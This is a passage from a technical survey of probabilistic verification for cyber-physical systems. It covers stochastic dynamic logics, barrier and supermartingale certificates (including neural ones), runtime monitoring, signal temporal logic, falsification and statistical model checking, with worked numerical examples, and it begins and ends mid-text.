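Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets of runs. A union of countably many measurable sets is measurable, but a union of uncountably many may not be. This matters for SdL because ⟨α⟩f is a supremum over uncountably many stopping times. The original proof that such formulas are measurable uses only rational times, which are countable. It relies on the claim that the value at an irrational time is a limit of values at nearby rational times, because the state changes continuously except for jumps.

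Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021), in *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that this argument fails when the condition itself can switch between true and false. In their example, x starts at 0 and grows at rate 1 until it reaches 3. The condition x² = 2 is true only at time √2, which is irrational, so checking only rational times would miss it.

This example refutes the proof, but it does not show that the original definition fails, because every run in the example satisfies the condition at some time and the probability is therefore 1. For a single stochastic differential equation and a condition in real arithmetic, the measurable projection theorem shows that the set of such runs is measurable if the probability space is complete, meaning that every subset of a set with probability zero is measurable. The gap also does not affect the rule for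 bounding probabilities, because that rule uses a continuous f, whose supremum over rational times equals its supremum over all times.

Roberts and colleagues repair the semantics by fixing a countable set T of times at which a differential equation may stop, because a supremum over T is always measurable. They call a formula valid if there is some T such that the formula is true for T and for every larger countable set. In the example, any T that contains √2 meets this condition.

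The drawback is that T cannot depend on chance. A Brownian particle that starts at 0 will eventually reach 1 with probability one, but the time varies from run to run. The probability that the particle is exactly at 1 is zero at any fixed time, and therefore also zero across countably many fixed times. If a designer describes a thin wall as the unsafe set x = 1, the system looks safe in the repaired logic even though the particle will hit the wall with probability one. Writing the unsafe set as x ≥ 1 avoids the problem. Immediately after reaching 1, the particle almost surely spends some time above it, which the logic detects if T includes all rational times.

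The 2021 version also allows nondeterministic choices. It addresses a problem in dL, where a safety claim is true if the model accidentally excludes every dangerous run. Roberts and colleagues add a third truth value, "indeterminate", and a program called **fail**. If a designer writes a controller to execute **fail** when none of its options apply, a safety claim about it becomes indeterminate instead of true.

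Their version also makes the generator L part of the language, so a prover could calculate Lf with rules for sums and products. By Itô's formula and the paper's own definition, L(fg) is g·Lf + f·Lg plus a term for the noise that f and g share, but the printed product rule mistakenly halves that last term.

The error would make a prover unsound. Suppose the drift of the rotating point is only −x/4 and −y/4, with the same noise as before. The correct generator of f = x² + y² is then f/2, and because the noise in f still cancels, f grows at exactly this rate in every run, rising from 1/3 to 1 in about 2.2 time units. The printed rule gives Lf = 0, which would let a prover derive that f reaches 1 with probability at most 1/3, although it is certain to do so. The error is easy to correct, and a machine-checked soundness proof would have exposed it.

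The proof system is also weaker than it could be. Its rule for differential invariants applies only if σ = 0, so it cannot prove that the original rotating point keeps its distance from the origin. Itô's formula would justify a stronger rule that requires only the noise in f to vanish. Roberts and colleagues present their work as groundwork for a prover, using the substitution method that gave KeYmaera X its small core. Their only rule for equations with noise is the probability bound above, and they suggest adding rules based on sharper inequalities.

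### Components that communicate

*Extending Hybrid CSP with Probability and Stochasticity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) adds randomness to hybrid Hoare logic and its programming language, hybrid CSP (communicating sequential processes). The parallel components share no variables and exchange values over channels. A message can interrupt a stochastic differential equation. If several messages are ready at once, their weights determine the probability of each being chosen, so a message with weight 3 is chosen over one with weight 1 three times out of four.

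A specification in this logic consists of a condition at the start, an assumption about messages from the environment, a condition at the end, and a condition during the run. The rule for random choice averages the probability bounds of the branches, weighted by the chance of taking each branch. If a property holds with probability at least 0.9 after one branch and at least 0.5 after the other, and the program takes the first branch with probability 0.7, the property holds with probability at least 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

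Peng and colleagues use SdL's generator rule for stochastic differential equations. Their proof that formulas are measurable also uses the continuity of runs to go from rational numbers to all real numbers, so it has the gap that Roberts and colleagues later found in SdL.

Peng and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that follows a straight path while noise disturbs its motion. Whenever it is off the path, it heads back at a 45-degree angle. They apply the rule to f = |y|, where y is its sideways deviation, and conclude that the deviation reaches λ with probability at most p if it is at most λp at the start. A safety level of 99.98% means p = 0.0002, so the initial deviation would have to be at most λ/5000.

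This proof is invalid because the rule requires f to have continuous second derivatives, and |y| has a kink at 0. Ignoring the kink leads to a false conclusion. An aircraft that starts exactly on the path satisfies the condition for every positive p, so the proof would imply that the noise never makes it deviate by λ, no matter how small λ is.

A valid proof can use the remaining distance along the path. Let e be the position where the path ends, and assume that the heading θ changes smoothly as the aircraft crosses the path, which the Lipschitz condition requires. Let

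f = y² + (√2/v)(e − x).

Its generator is 2vy sin θ + 1 − √2 cos θ. The first term is never positive because the aircraft always heads towards the path, and 1 − √2 cos θ is never positive because cos θ is at least 1/√2 for angles up to 45 degrees.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second along a path of 10 kilometres, and the noise has a standard deviation of one metre after one second. If the aircraft starts on the path, f is initially about 141. At a deviation of 100 metres f would be at least 10,000, so the probability of such a deviation is at most 1.4%. The domain must also limit y, for example to 200 metres on either side. The bound does not depend on how strongly the controller steers back to the path, so the true probability may be much smaller. Peng and colleagues work through their example by hand and name no tool that implements the logic.

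### Connecting separate logics

Real controllers are usually written in a language such as Java or C, whose integers have a limited range. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate logic for each part of a system and connects them. Each logic has to supply its variables, basic formulas and programs, and their meanings. A state of the combined system is a pair of states, one from each logic, and extra formulas relate variables across the two. Programs from both logics can then appear in the same loop.

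Their case study is a car approaching a stop sign, much like the braking car from the dL section, but with a controller written in Java. They verify the controller in KeY, a prover for Java programs, and the car's motion in KeYmaera X. The Java program stores distance, speed and acceleration as whole numbers, in hundredths of the units in the physical model. Rounding can therefore change distance and speed by up to half a hundredth. To compensate, the controller's braking test adds one hundredth to the speed and subtracts one hundredth from the distance.

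For the car from the dL section, travelling at 20 metres per second, this raises the distance required for accelerating from 42.81 to 42.87 metres. The braking test also contains the term 10,000(v + 1)², with v in centimetres per second. This term would overflow in 32-bit arithmetic above about 4.6 metres per second, so the proof has to cover machine arithmetic as well as the physics.

The combined logic can express the safety of the whole loop, which neither prover's own logic can. Teuber and colleagues use it to derive from the two component proofs that the car never passes the sign, however many rounds the loop runs. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that all the combination rules are sound. They also show that the combined logic is relatively complete if both component logics are and some further conditions hold. One condition is that the logics can compare whole numbers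 with each other, which lets a proof count the rounds of a shared loop. They leave a practical tool for such combined proofs to future work, and report that proofs of this size are already too large to handle with pen and paper alone.

The framework does not yet handle randomness. It defines a program's meaning as a set of pairs of start and end states, which records the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It can model gusts of wind as a nondeterministic disturbance within fixed limits, but not as normally distributed noise.

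## How can a failure probability be bounded without computing it?

SdL's rule for stochastic differential equations proves that a system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state, without dividing the state space into cells or solving the equations. Control engineers make this kind of argument with a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose behaviour along runs shows that the system cannot reach an unsafe state, or does so only with small probability.

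Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems in 2004. For a system without randomness, the certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases along a run.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never reach a state with B > 0, so the system is safe for unlimited time. For example, without its noise, the system from the first section is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k). It starts at 0.1 and is unsafe when |x| reaches 1. The function B = x² − 0.25 is −0.24 at the start and at least 0.75 in every unsafe state, and it never increases because each step shrinks x² by 36%. For a differential equation, the third condition means the derivative of B is never positive, so −B is a differential invariant in dL.

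This proof fails when the noise is restored, because a large enough push can carry the system from any state to any other, so B increases on some runs. The stochastic version only requires that, on average, B does not increase or increases slowly.

### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. One example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If M is a supermartingale that starts at M₀ and is never negative, Ville's inequality states that for every λ > 0

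P(M ever reaches λ) ≤ M₀/λ.

A gambler who starts with £1 and never borrows therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever owning £100, whatever the betting strategy.

To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops on reaching λ. Stopping does not make the games more favourable, so the expected wealth after n rounds is still at most M₀. Let p be the probability that the gambler has stopped by then. The wealth is at least λ if the gambler has stopped and at least 0 otherwise, so the expected wealth is at least λp. Therefore p ≤ M₀/λ for every n, and the same bound holds over unlimited time. M must be non-negative, because a gambler with unlimited credit who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin reaches £100 with probability one.

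Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas published the stochastic barrier certificate in 2007. In discrete time, it is a function V that is never negative, is at least λ in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that grows by at most c in each step. To bound the probability of failure within N steps, let

M(k) = V(x(k)) + c(N − k).

The second term falls by c in each step and cancels the growth of V, so M is a supermartingale. M starts at V(x(0)) + cN and is at least λ whenever the system is unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most (V(x(0)) + cN)/λ. SdL's rule is the continuous-time version of this argument for c = 0, with the generator in place of the average change per step.

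### One system and four certificates

For the noisy system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k), the simplest choice is V = x². The push w has mean 0 and variance 0.001, so the expected value of V after one step is 0.64x² + 0.001, which is at most V + 0.001. With V(0.1) = 0.01 and λ = 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most

0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.11.

A second choice is V = exp(180x²). If w is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², a standard formula gives the expected value of exp(s(m + w)²) as exp(sm²/(1 − 2sσ²)) divided by √(1 − 2sσ²). For s = 180 and σ² = 0.001, 1 − 2sσ² = 0.64. With m = 0.8x, m² = 0.64x², so the factors of 0.64 in the exponent cancel and the expected value after one step is exactly V/0.8 = 1.25V.

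Since V now grows by a factor instead of a fixed amount, the supermartingale is 1.25^(100−k) × V(x(k)). It starts at 1.25¹⁰⁰ × e^1.8, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, and is at least e^180, or about 1.5 × 10⁷⁸, in every unsafe state. The probability of failure within 100 steps is therefore at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸.

This system is simple enough that we can check the bounds directly. The state x(k) is normally distributed at every step, and adding up the probabilities that |x(k)| ≥ 1 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁸ for 100 steps. The table also includes two other certificates.

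| V | Expected value after one step | Bound for 100 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | at most V + 0.001 | 0.11 | 1 (no information) |
| x⁴ | at most V + 0.0000093 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| exp(180x²) | 1.25V | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 1 (no information) |
| exp(170x²) | at most V + 10.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Direct calculation | | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |

All of these bounds are sound, but the first is too high by a factor of more than 10⁷⁶. A weak bound may therefore reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous system. The best certificate also depends on the time limit. The factor 1.25 compounds, so the bound from exp(180x²) becomes useless after about 800 steps, sooner than the one from x². The slightly flatter function exp(170x²) grows by at most a fixed amount per step, so its bound stays useful for far longer. No certificate can give a useful bound for unlimited time,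 because normally distributed noise will eventually carry the system to an unsafe state with probability one.

The weak bound's one advantage is that it uses only the mean and variance of the noise. Suppose the push is usually 0 but, once in 1,210 steps on average, is 1.1 or −1.1 with equal probability. Its variance is still 0.001, and any nonzero push makes the system unsafe at once. The probability of failure within 100 steps is about 8%, close to the bound of 11%. The bounds from the exponential functions hold only if large pushes are as rare as in a normal distribution, which is hard to confirm for real gusts of wind.

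### Searching for a polynomial

Certificates avoid the huge finite models that make interval MDPs impractical for systems with many variables. Abate (2025) points out in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that the difficulty then becomes finding the certificate.

Sum-of-squares optimisation automates the search for polynomial barrier certificates. If the system's dynamics are polynomial, every condition on such a certificate requires some polynomial to be non-negative, either everywhere or on a given set. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares, such as 2x² − 4x + 3 = 2(x − 1)² + 1, is never negative. Finding such a sum is a convex optimisation problem, for which efficient solvers exist.

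Suppose the solver looks for a certificate V = ax² for the noisy system, with λ = 1. The growth condition requires V + c minus the expected next value of V to be non-negative. This difference is 0.36ax² + (c − 0.001a), which is a sum of squares if a ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0.001a. The condition on unsafe states only has to hold where x² ≥ 1, so the solver looks for a number t ≥ 0 that makes ax² − 1 − t(x² − 1) a sum of squares. Such a t exists exactly when a ≥ 1. Under these conditions, the 100-step bound 0.01a + 100c has a minimum of 0.11, at a = 1 and c = 0.001. A tighter bound requires a certificate of higher degree. The table shows that x⁴ lowers the bound to 0.001, and x⁶ would lower it to about 0.00003.

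*PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) is a tool that searches several degrees in parallel and handles systems with and without noise, in discrete and continuous time. According to Abate and colleagues in the 2025 competition report, it is the first tool to offer stochastic barrier certificates. The user can specify the minimum probability of safety to prove, or fix λ and let the tool maximise that probability.

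The search takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. To express a polynomial of degree 8 as a sum of squares, the solver must find a symmetric matrix with one row for every product of variables of degree up to 4. With two variables, the matrix has 15 rows and 120 unknown entries. With ten, it has 1,001 rows and about 500,000 unknown entries. As with control barrier functions, the result needs a separate check because of rounding errors.

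### Neural networks that propose certificates

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, note that even some simple stable systems have no polynomial certificate of stability. They use a neural network as the certificate instead. A learner trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sample states, and a verifier then checks them over the whole state space. If the check fails at some states, the learner trains the network further on these counterexamples. A proof depends only on the verifier, so the training method need not be reliable.

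Their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function V whose expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 at every step until the system reaches a target region. This proves that the system reaches the target with probability one, in at most V(x(0))/ε steps on average. If V starts at 3 and ε is 0.01, the average is at most 300 steps.

The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. It extends the result to the states in between with Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the change in its input. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the system's dynamics and the controller. If the present state moves by τ:

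- V at the present state changes by at most L_V·τ.
- The controller's output changes by at most L_π·τ, so for the same noise the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ.
- V at the next state changes by at most L_V·L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

The two changes in V add up to at most Kτ, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). The verifier therefore checks that the expected next value of V is more than Kτ below its current value at every grid point. For example, if L_V = 2 and the other two constants are 1, then K = 6, and with τ = 0.002 the expected fall must be more than 0.012. The expected value has no simple formula because V is a neural network. Averaging over random samples would give only a statistical estimate, so the verifier divides the possible noise values into cells and uses an upper bound on V for each cell.

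Lechner and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two state variables, a linear system and an inverted pendulum, both with bounded noise. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the certificates had one. The loop found valid certificates after four rounds for the linear system and two for the pendulum. These certificates prove that each system reaches a small region around its target state with probability one, but the method assumes that the system then stays there.

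The number of grid points, like the number of cells in an interval MDP, grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 500 points per variable, two variables require 250,000 points and four require about 62 billion.

### High probabilities need steep certificates

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extended the method to reach-avoid properties, which require a system to reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. To prove that this happens with probability at least p, a non-negative function V has to meet three conditions:

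- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, the expected value of V falls by at least some ε > 0 per step wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p).

By Ville's inequality, V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. The system cannot avoid both this level and the target forever, because V would keep falling by ε on average and eventually become negative. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

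The second condition is a problem when p is close to 1. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. If these sets are 0.5 apart, L_V is at least about two million, and the grid has to be extremely fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) solves this by training the network to represent the logarithm of V. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so the minimum Lipschitz constant falls to about 28. In one of the paper's examples, with p = 0.9999, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction.

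Badings and colleagues also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. The usual bound for a network is the product of the bounds for its layers, which can be much too large because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once. Their method gives each unit a weight that reflects its effect on later layers. In an example network with two hidden units, the weights reduce the bound from 10 to 6, and separating out the linear part of each ReLU reduces it further to 4.

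They compared this method with their own implementation of the original one, using certificates and controllers with three hidden layers of 128 units each. Each method had 30 minutes per attempt, and a result counted if at least eight of ten attempts succeeded.

| System | Variables | Highest probability proved, original method | Highest probability proved, new method | Average time, new method |
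|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

With four variables, the new method proved probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts. The main remaining obstacle is therefore the number of variables rather than high probabilities. The loop also adjusts the controller while it looks for a certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted controller, not the one the user supplied.

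### Building the conditions into training

Certificates for stochastic differential equations are harder to check because the generator contains second derivatives of V. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) uses a function that is at most 1 in the initial states and at least β in the unsafe ones, and whose generator is negative everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. The system then reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% for β = 20. ReLU networks are unsuitable as certificates here because they have kinks, so the paper uses smooth activation functions.

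This method needs no separate verifier. It divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell, a bound on how far the network could violate each condition. The training loss is the weighted sum of these bounds. If it reaches zero, the conditions hold at every point of the state space and the certificate is valid. During training, the method splits the cells with the largest possible violations and can later merge neighbouring cells to limit their number.

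Kong and colleagues also prove that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink. Such a network will therefore pass as a certificate once the cells are small enough, but training is not guaranteed to find one. In their experiments, the method works for systems with up to five variables, whereas the earlier examples they cite for stochastic differential equations had two. It can also train a controller together with its certificate.

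For larger systems, random sample states can replace the cells, which scales to at least ten variables in the reported experiments. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. The guarantee is much weaker than a valid certificate. If V can rise on average in that small part, Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the system may spend a lot of time there.

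### Requirements on infinite runs

A system may have requirements other than reaching a goal safely. A drone may have to return to its charging station again and again, and a server may have to answer every request eventually. Both are omega-regular properties, meaning properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. Omega-regular properties include everything that linear temporal logic can express with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

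To verify such a property, the prover runs the automaton alongside the system. The requirement then becomes a finite list of conditions of the form "the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often", where A and B are sets of combined states. For the server, A could contain the states in which a request is waiting and B those in which the server replies. If the server stops replying while a request is waiting, the run visits A infinitely often and B only finitely often, which violates the condition.

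A Streett supermartingale proves that such a condition holds with probability one. It is a non-negative function W whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount in every state of A outside B, may rise in B, and never rises in any other state. Because W cannot go below zero, these decreases cannot continue forever unless visits to B allow W to rise again.

This rule is sound but incomplete, as an example from Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) shows. A casino gives a gambler $1 and tosses a fair coin for $1 at a time. The gambler may continue on credit, but while in debt wins each toss with a probability below one half, say 0.4. A gambler who is $1 in debt then has a 2/3 chance of ever getting back to zero and a 1/3 chance of staying in debt forever. After each recovery, the gambler eventually falls into debt again and faces the same odds, so with probability one the gambler eventually stays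 in debt forever.

In this example, A contains the states without debt and B is empty. If a Streett supermartingale existed, the expected number of visits to A would be at most the supermartingale's initial value divided by the fixed amount. But with a fair coin, the gambler's expected time to go into debt is infinite. The expected number of visits to A is therefore also infinite, so no Streett supermartingale can prove the property, even though it is true.

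Abate and Ichtchenko present the first complete supermartingale rules for omega-regular properties that use ordinary real-valued functions. They split each property into two simpler kinds of claim that existing rules can prove: that the system enters certain regions with probability one, and that it then stays in them with some probability. The rules are complete for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as the casino. If a property holds with probability one, the rules can prove it, and otherwise they can prove a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability. The splitting also works for real-valued states, but there is still no complete rule of this kind for systems like the noisy example.

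Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but it does not provide a way to find one. For the noisy system with a limit of 100 steps, one certificate is the function V that gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the remaining steps. V is 1 in every unsafe state, its expected value never rises, and its initial value is exactly the failure probability, so computing it means solving the original problem. A search also covers only functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials of degree 4 or networks of a given size, and there may be no certificate of that form. Even with a complete proof rule, a failed search therefore does not show that the property is false.

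One possible source of supermartingales is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to collect rewards. Its algorithms estimate a value function, the expected total of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, this function contains a Streett supermartingale.

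The first design gives the controller a reward of 1 in every state of B and in every state from which the system will never visit A or B again. The certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − value. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the system moves steadily towards a region that gives the reward forever. The value is 8.1 two steps before the region, 9 one step before it and 10 inside it, so W falls from 1.9 to 1 to 0 over those two steps.

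The theorem assumes that the controller already satisfies the property with probability one, and that the expected time to the next reward is bounded. The casino violates the second assumption. The experiments used small grid worlds, where the value function can be calculated by solving a system of equations. On larger problems, a learned value function is approximate, so it would need the same verification as any other proposed certificate.

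### Watching a certificate in operation

A certificate is valid for the model, but the real system may behave differently. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that observes the real system and raises an alarm if the certificate's value does not fall as it should. The condition only concerns averages, so a single rise does not show that it is violated, and the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

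The monitor checks the certificate by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and converts every change in the certificate into a score of at least −1. Before each step, it chooses a stake between 0 and 1, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. If the certificate is valid, the expected score is never positive, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, if the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, the probability that a valid certificate ever triggers the alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

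In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill towards a target. In each step it either moves 0.01 forwards or slips back the same distance, and in the model it slips with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a constant stake of 1/2, a slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average multiplier is 1. If a steeper slope makes it slip half the time, the wealth typically reaches 100 after about 50 steps.

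The monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is not in danger. If the robot slips with probability 0.35, it still advances by 0.003 per step on average and will reach its target, but the certificate requires 0.005, so the monitor will probably raise an alarm. Missing a violation is a more serious error, and the 1% limit does not cover it because it applies only to false alarms. The monitor may miss violations that are small or brief. In experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues, giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states helped to detect violations confined to part of the state space. But the monitor has no information about states that the system has not yet visited.

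## What can be guaranteed from sampled runs alone?

Barrier certificates and interval MDPs start from the system's equations. Engineers often lack usable equations, for example when a controller steers by camera images, but they can still run the system or a simulator and record what happens. They need a precise way to judge each recorded run and a way to draw conclusions about runs they have not seen.

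### Scoring a run

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes timed properties of real-valued signals. Its basic formulas have the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state x. Like PCTL, STL combines its basic formulas with "not", "and" and "until", but it attaches time intervals to the temporal operators and has no probabilities. G_[a,b] φ means that φ is true at every moment between a and b time units from now, and F_[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some moment in that interval.

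Every STL formula also has a robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the standard rules:

- The value of h(x) ≥ 0 is h(x).
- "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.
- G takes the smallest value in its interval, and F takes the largest.

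Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane, recorded once a second, is 0.2, 0.5, 1.6, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.3 metres. The car must stay within 2 metres of the centre, and whenever it is more than 1 metre away, it must return to within 1 metre in at most two seconds.

The first requirement is G_[0,5](2 − x ≥ 0). The smallest value of 2 − x is 0.4, so the robustness is 0.4.

The second requirement is G_[0,3] F_[0,2](1 − x ≥ 0). For each of the first four readings, the car must be inside the band at that reading or within the next two seconds. The values of 1 − x are 0.8, 0.5, −0.6, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.7. F takes the largest of every three consecutive values, which gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, and G takes the smallest of these, 0.2. The robustness of both requirements together is 0.2, the smaller of 0.4 and 0.2. With a deadline of one second, the largest value in the window starting at the third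 reading would be −0.4, so the run would violate the requirement.

A robustness of 0.2 means that the run would still pass if every reading changed by less than 0.2 metres. It covers only the recorded readings, so it would miss a brief swerve between two of them. The value also depends on the units. If one requirement is in metres and another is in degrees, joining them with "and" compares unlike quantities, so the designer has to scale them sensibly.

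### Searching for a violation

Falsification is a search for an input that makes the robustness negative. The tool represents the input, such as the throttle over time, with a few numbers. It simulates the system, computes the robustness of the run, and uses the result to choose the next input. With robustness, the tool can tell that a run that came within 0.1 metres of the limit is a better place to continue the search than one that stayed 1.5 metres away, whereas a pass or fail result would be the same for both.

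*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the 2025 rules for the falsification tools category of the ARCH competition. The benchmarks include a collision-avoidance system for the F-16 and two systems with neural network controllers. Because the searches are partly random, each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

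A search that finds no violation does not prove that the system is safe. In a comparison in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the tool FREAK needed very few simulations when it succeeded, but it found no violation in two benchmarks where another tool, DTFAL, found one. An engineer who had used only FREAK could have wrongly concluded that both systems were safe.

A search that finds no failures also does not bound the probability of failure, because the optimiser chose the inputs rather than sampling them at random. Random inputs would allow such a bound, but a weak one. If one input in 10,000 causes a failure, 1,500 random simulations have an 86% chance of finding no failures.

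Some systems can be verified without relying on a search. The verifier in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes reachable sets, which contain all states the system can reach. It correctly proved or refuted STL formulas for linear systems with up to 1,000 state variables, each in under a minute.

### Estimating a probability

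In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed using random simulation to check whether a system satisfies a property with at least a given probability. This method, called statistical model checking, draws independent runs and checks the property on each. Each check is like the toss of a coin with an unknown success probability p.

The simplest approach fixes the number of runs, n, in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed success rate differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore requires 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on how many state variables the system has, whereas the number of cells in an interval MDP grows exponentially with the number of variables. But reducing the error by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many runs.

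A sequential test checks after each run whether more runs are needed. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) describes the usual version, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. To check whether p is at least 0.98, the user sets a margin on either side, such as 0.01, and the test decides between p ≥ 0.99 and p ≤ 0.97. If p lies between these values, either answer is acceptable.

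The test tracks a ratio, starting at 1, of how likely the results are under a success probability of 0.97 to how likely they are under 0.99. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3. The test rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. With no failures, it accepts after 145 runs. It rejects if three of the first 20 runs fail.

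If p is at least 0.99, the ratio is a non-negative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality from the previous section, the probability that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, or about 5%. The same argument with the inverse ratio bounds the probability of a wrong acceptance. If p is exactly 0.99, the test takes about 300 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs and similar error rates needs roughly 500.

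*Model-based Pre-clinical Trials for Medical Devices Using Statistical Model Checking* (2021) applies sequential tests to simulated patients. These tests are usually impractical in real clinical trials because following each patient can take years, but a simulator produces the next result immediately.

Nondeterministic choices are a problem for all these methods because a simulator must settle every choice before it can continue. Abate and colleagues report that the tool hpnmg settles them either at random or by using reinforcement learning to search for a policy that maximizes or minimizes the probability. The learned policy may not be the worst one, so the result can understate the risk.

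### When no run fails

Suppose N independent runs all succeed. If the failure rate were 0.001 or more, this would happen with probability at most 0.999^N, which falls below 5% at N = 2,995. So 2,995 successful runs with no failures support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. In general, N such runs support an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate at the same confidence.

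A single failure raises the number of runs required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Both figures follow from a formula used in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), in which k failures in N runs give a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution for the probability of safety. An engineer who repairs the fault has to start the count again from zero, because the earlier runs came from a different system.

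The calculation requires about three billion clean runs for a failure rate below 10⁻⁹. If each run lasts ten seconds and the simulator works in real time, as CARLA did in the driving experiments of Lindemann and colleagues, the runs would take about 950 years on one machine.

### Making rare events less rare

Importance splitting reduces the amount of simulation needed by dividing the path to a rare event into stages. To estimate how often two cars collide, a tool might start 1,000 runs and save the state of each run in which the cars come within 20 metres of each other. It then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh randomness, and saves the state of each run in which the cars come within 15 metres. It repeats this with shorter distances until some runs end in a collision. The estimated probability is the product of the success rates at each stage. If a tenth of the runs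 succeed in each of seven stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁷, from about 7,000 partial runs. Ordinary simulation would need ten million runs on average to produce one collision.

Abate and colleagues report results for two automated cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides. One of them can notice the other and turn back. In the safest configuration, splitting gave a collision probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary simulation recorded no collisions, so its estimate was zero. In a more dangerous configuration, the two methods gave 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 7.9 × 10⁻⁵. This agreement supports the splitting method for the more dangerous configuration, but simulation could not check the estimate for the safest one.

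The method requires a simulator that can save a state and restart from it, so it does not work on a real car. It also needs a good measure of progress towards failure. If most collisions came from a sudden steering fault at a distance of 50 metres, the engineer would learn little about them from runs selected for closeness. For STL properties, hpnmg derives the measure automatically.

### Predicting the rest of a run

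A system that is safe in 99% of runs may be in the middle of one of the others. Lindemann and colleagues monitor a run in progress. A recurrent neural network predicts the rest of the run from the part observed so far, and the monitor computes the robustness of the predicted run. Because the prediction may be too optimistic, they correct it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one:

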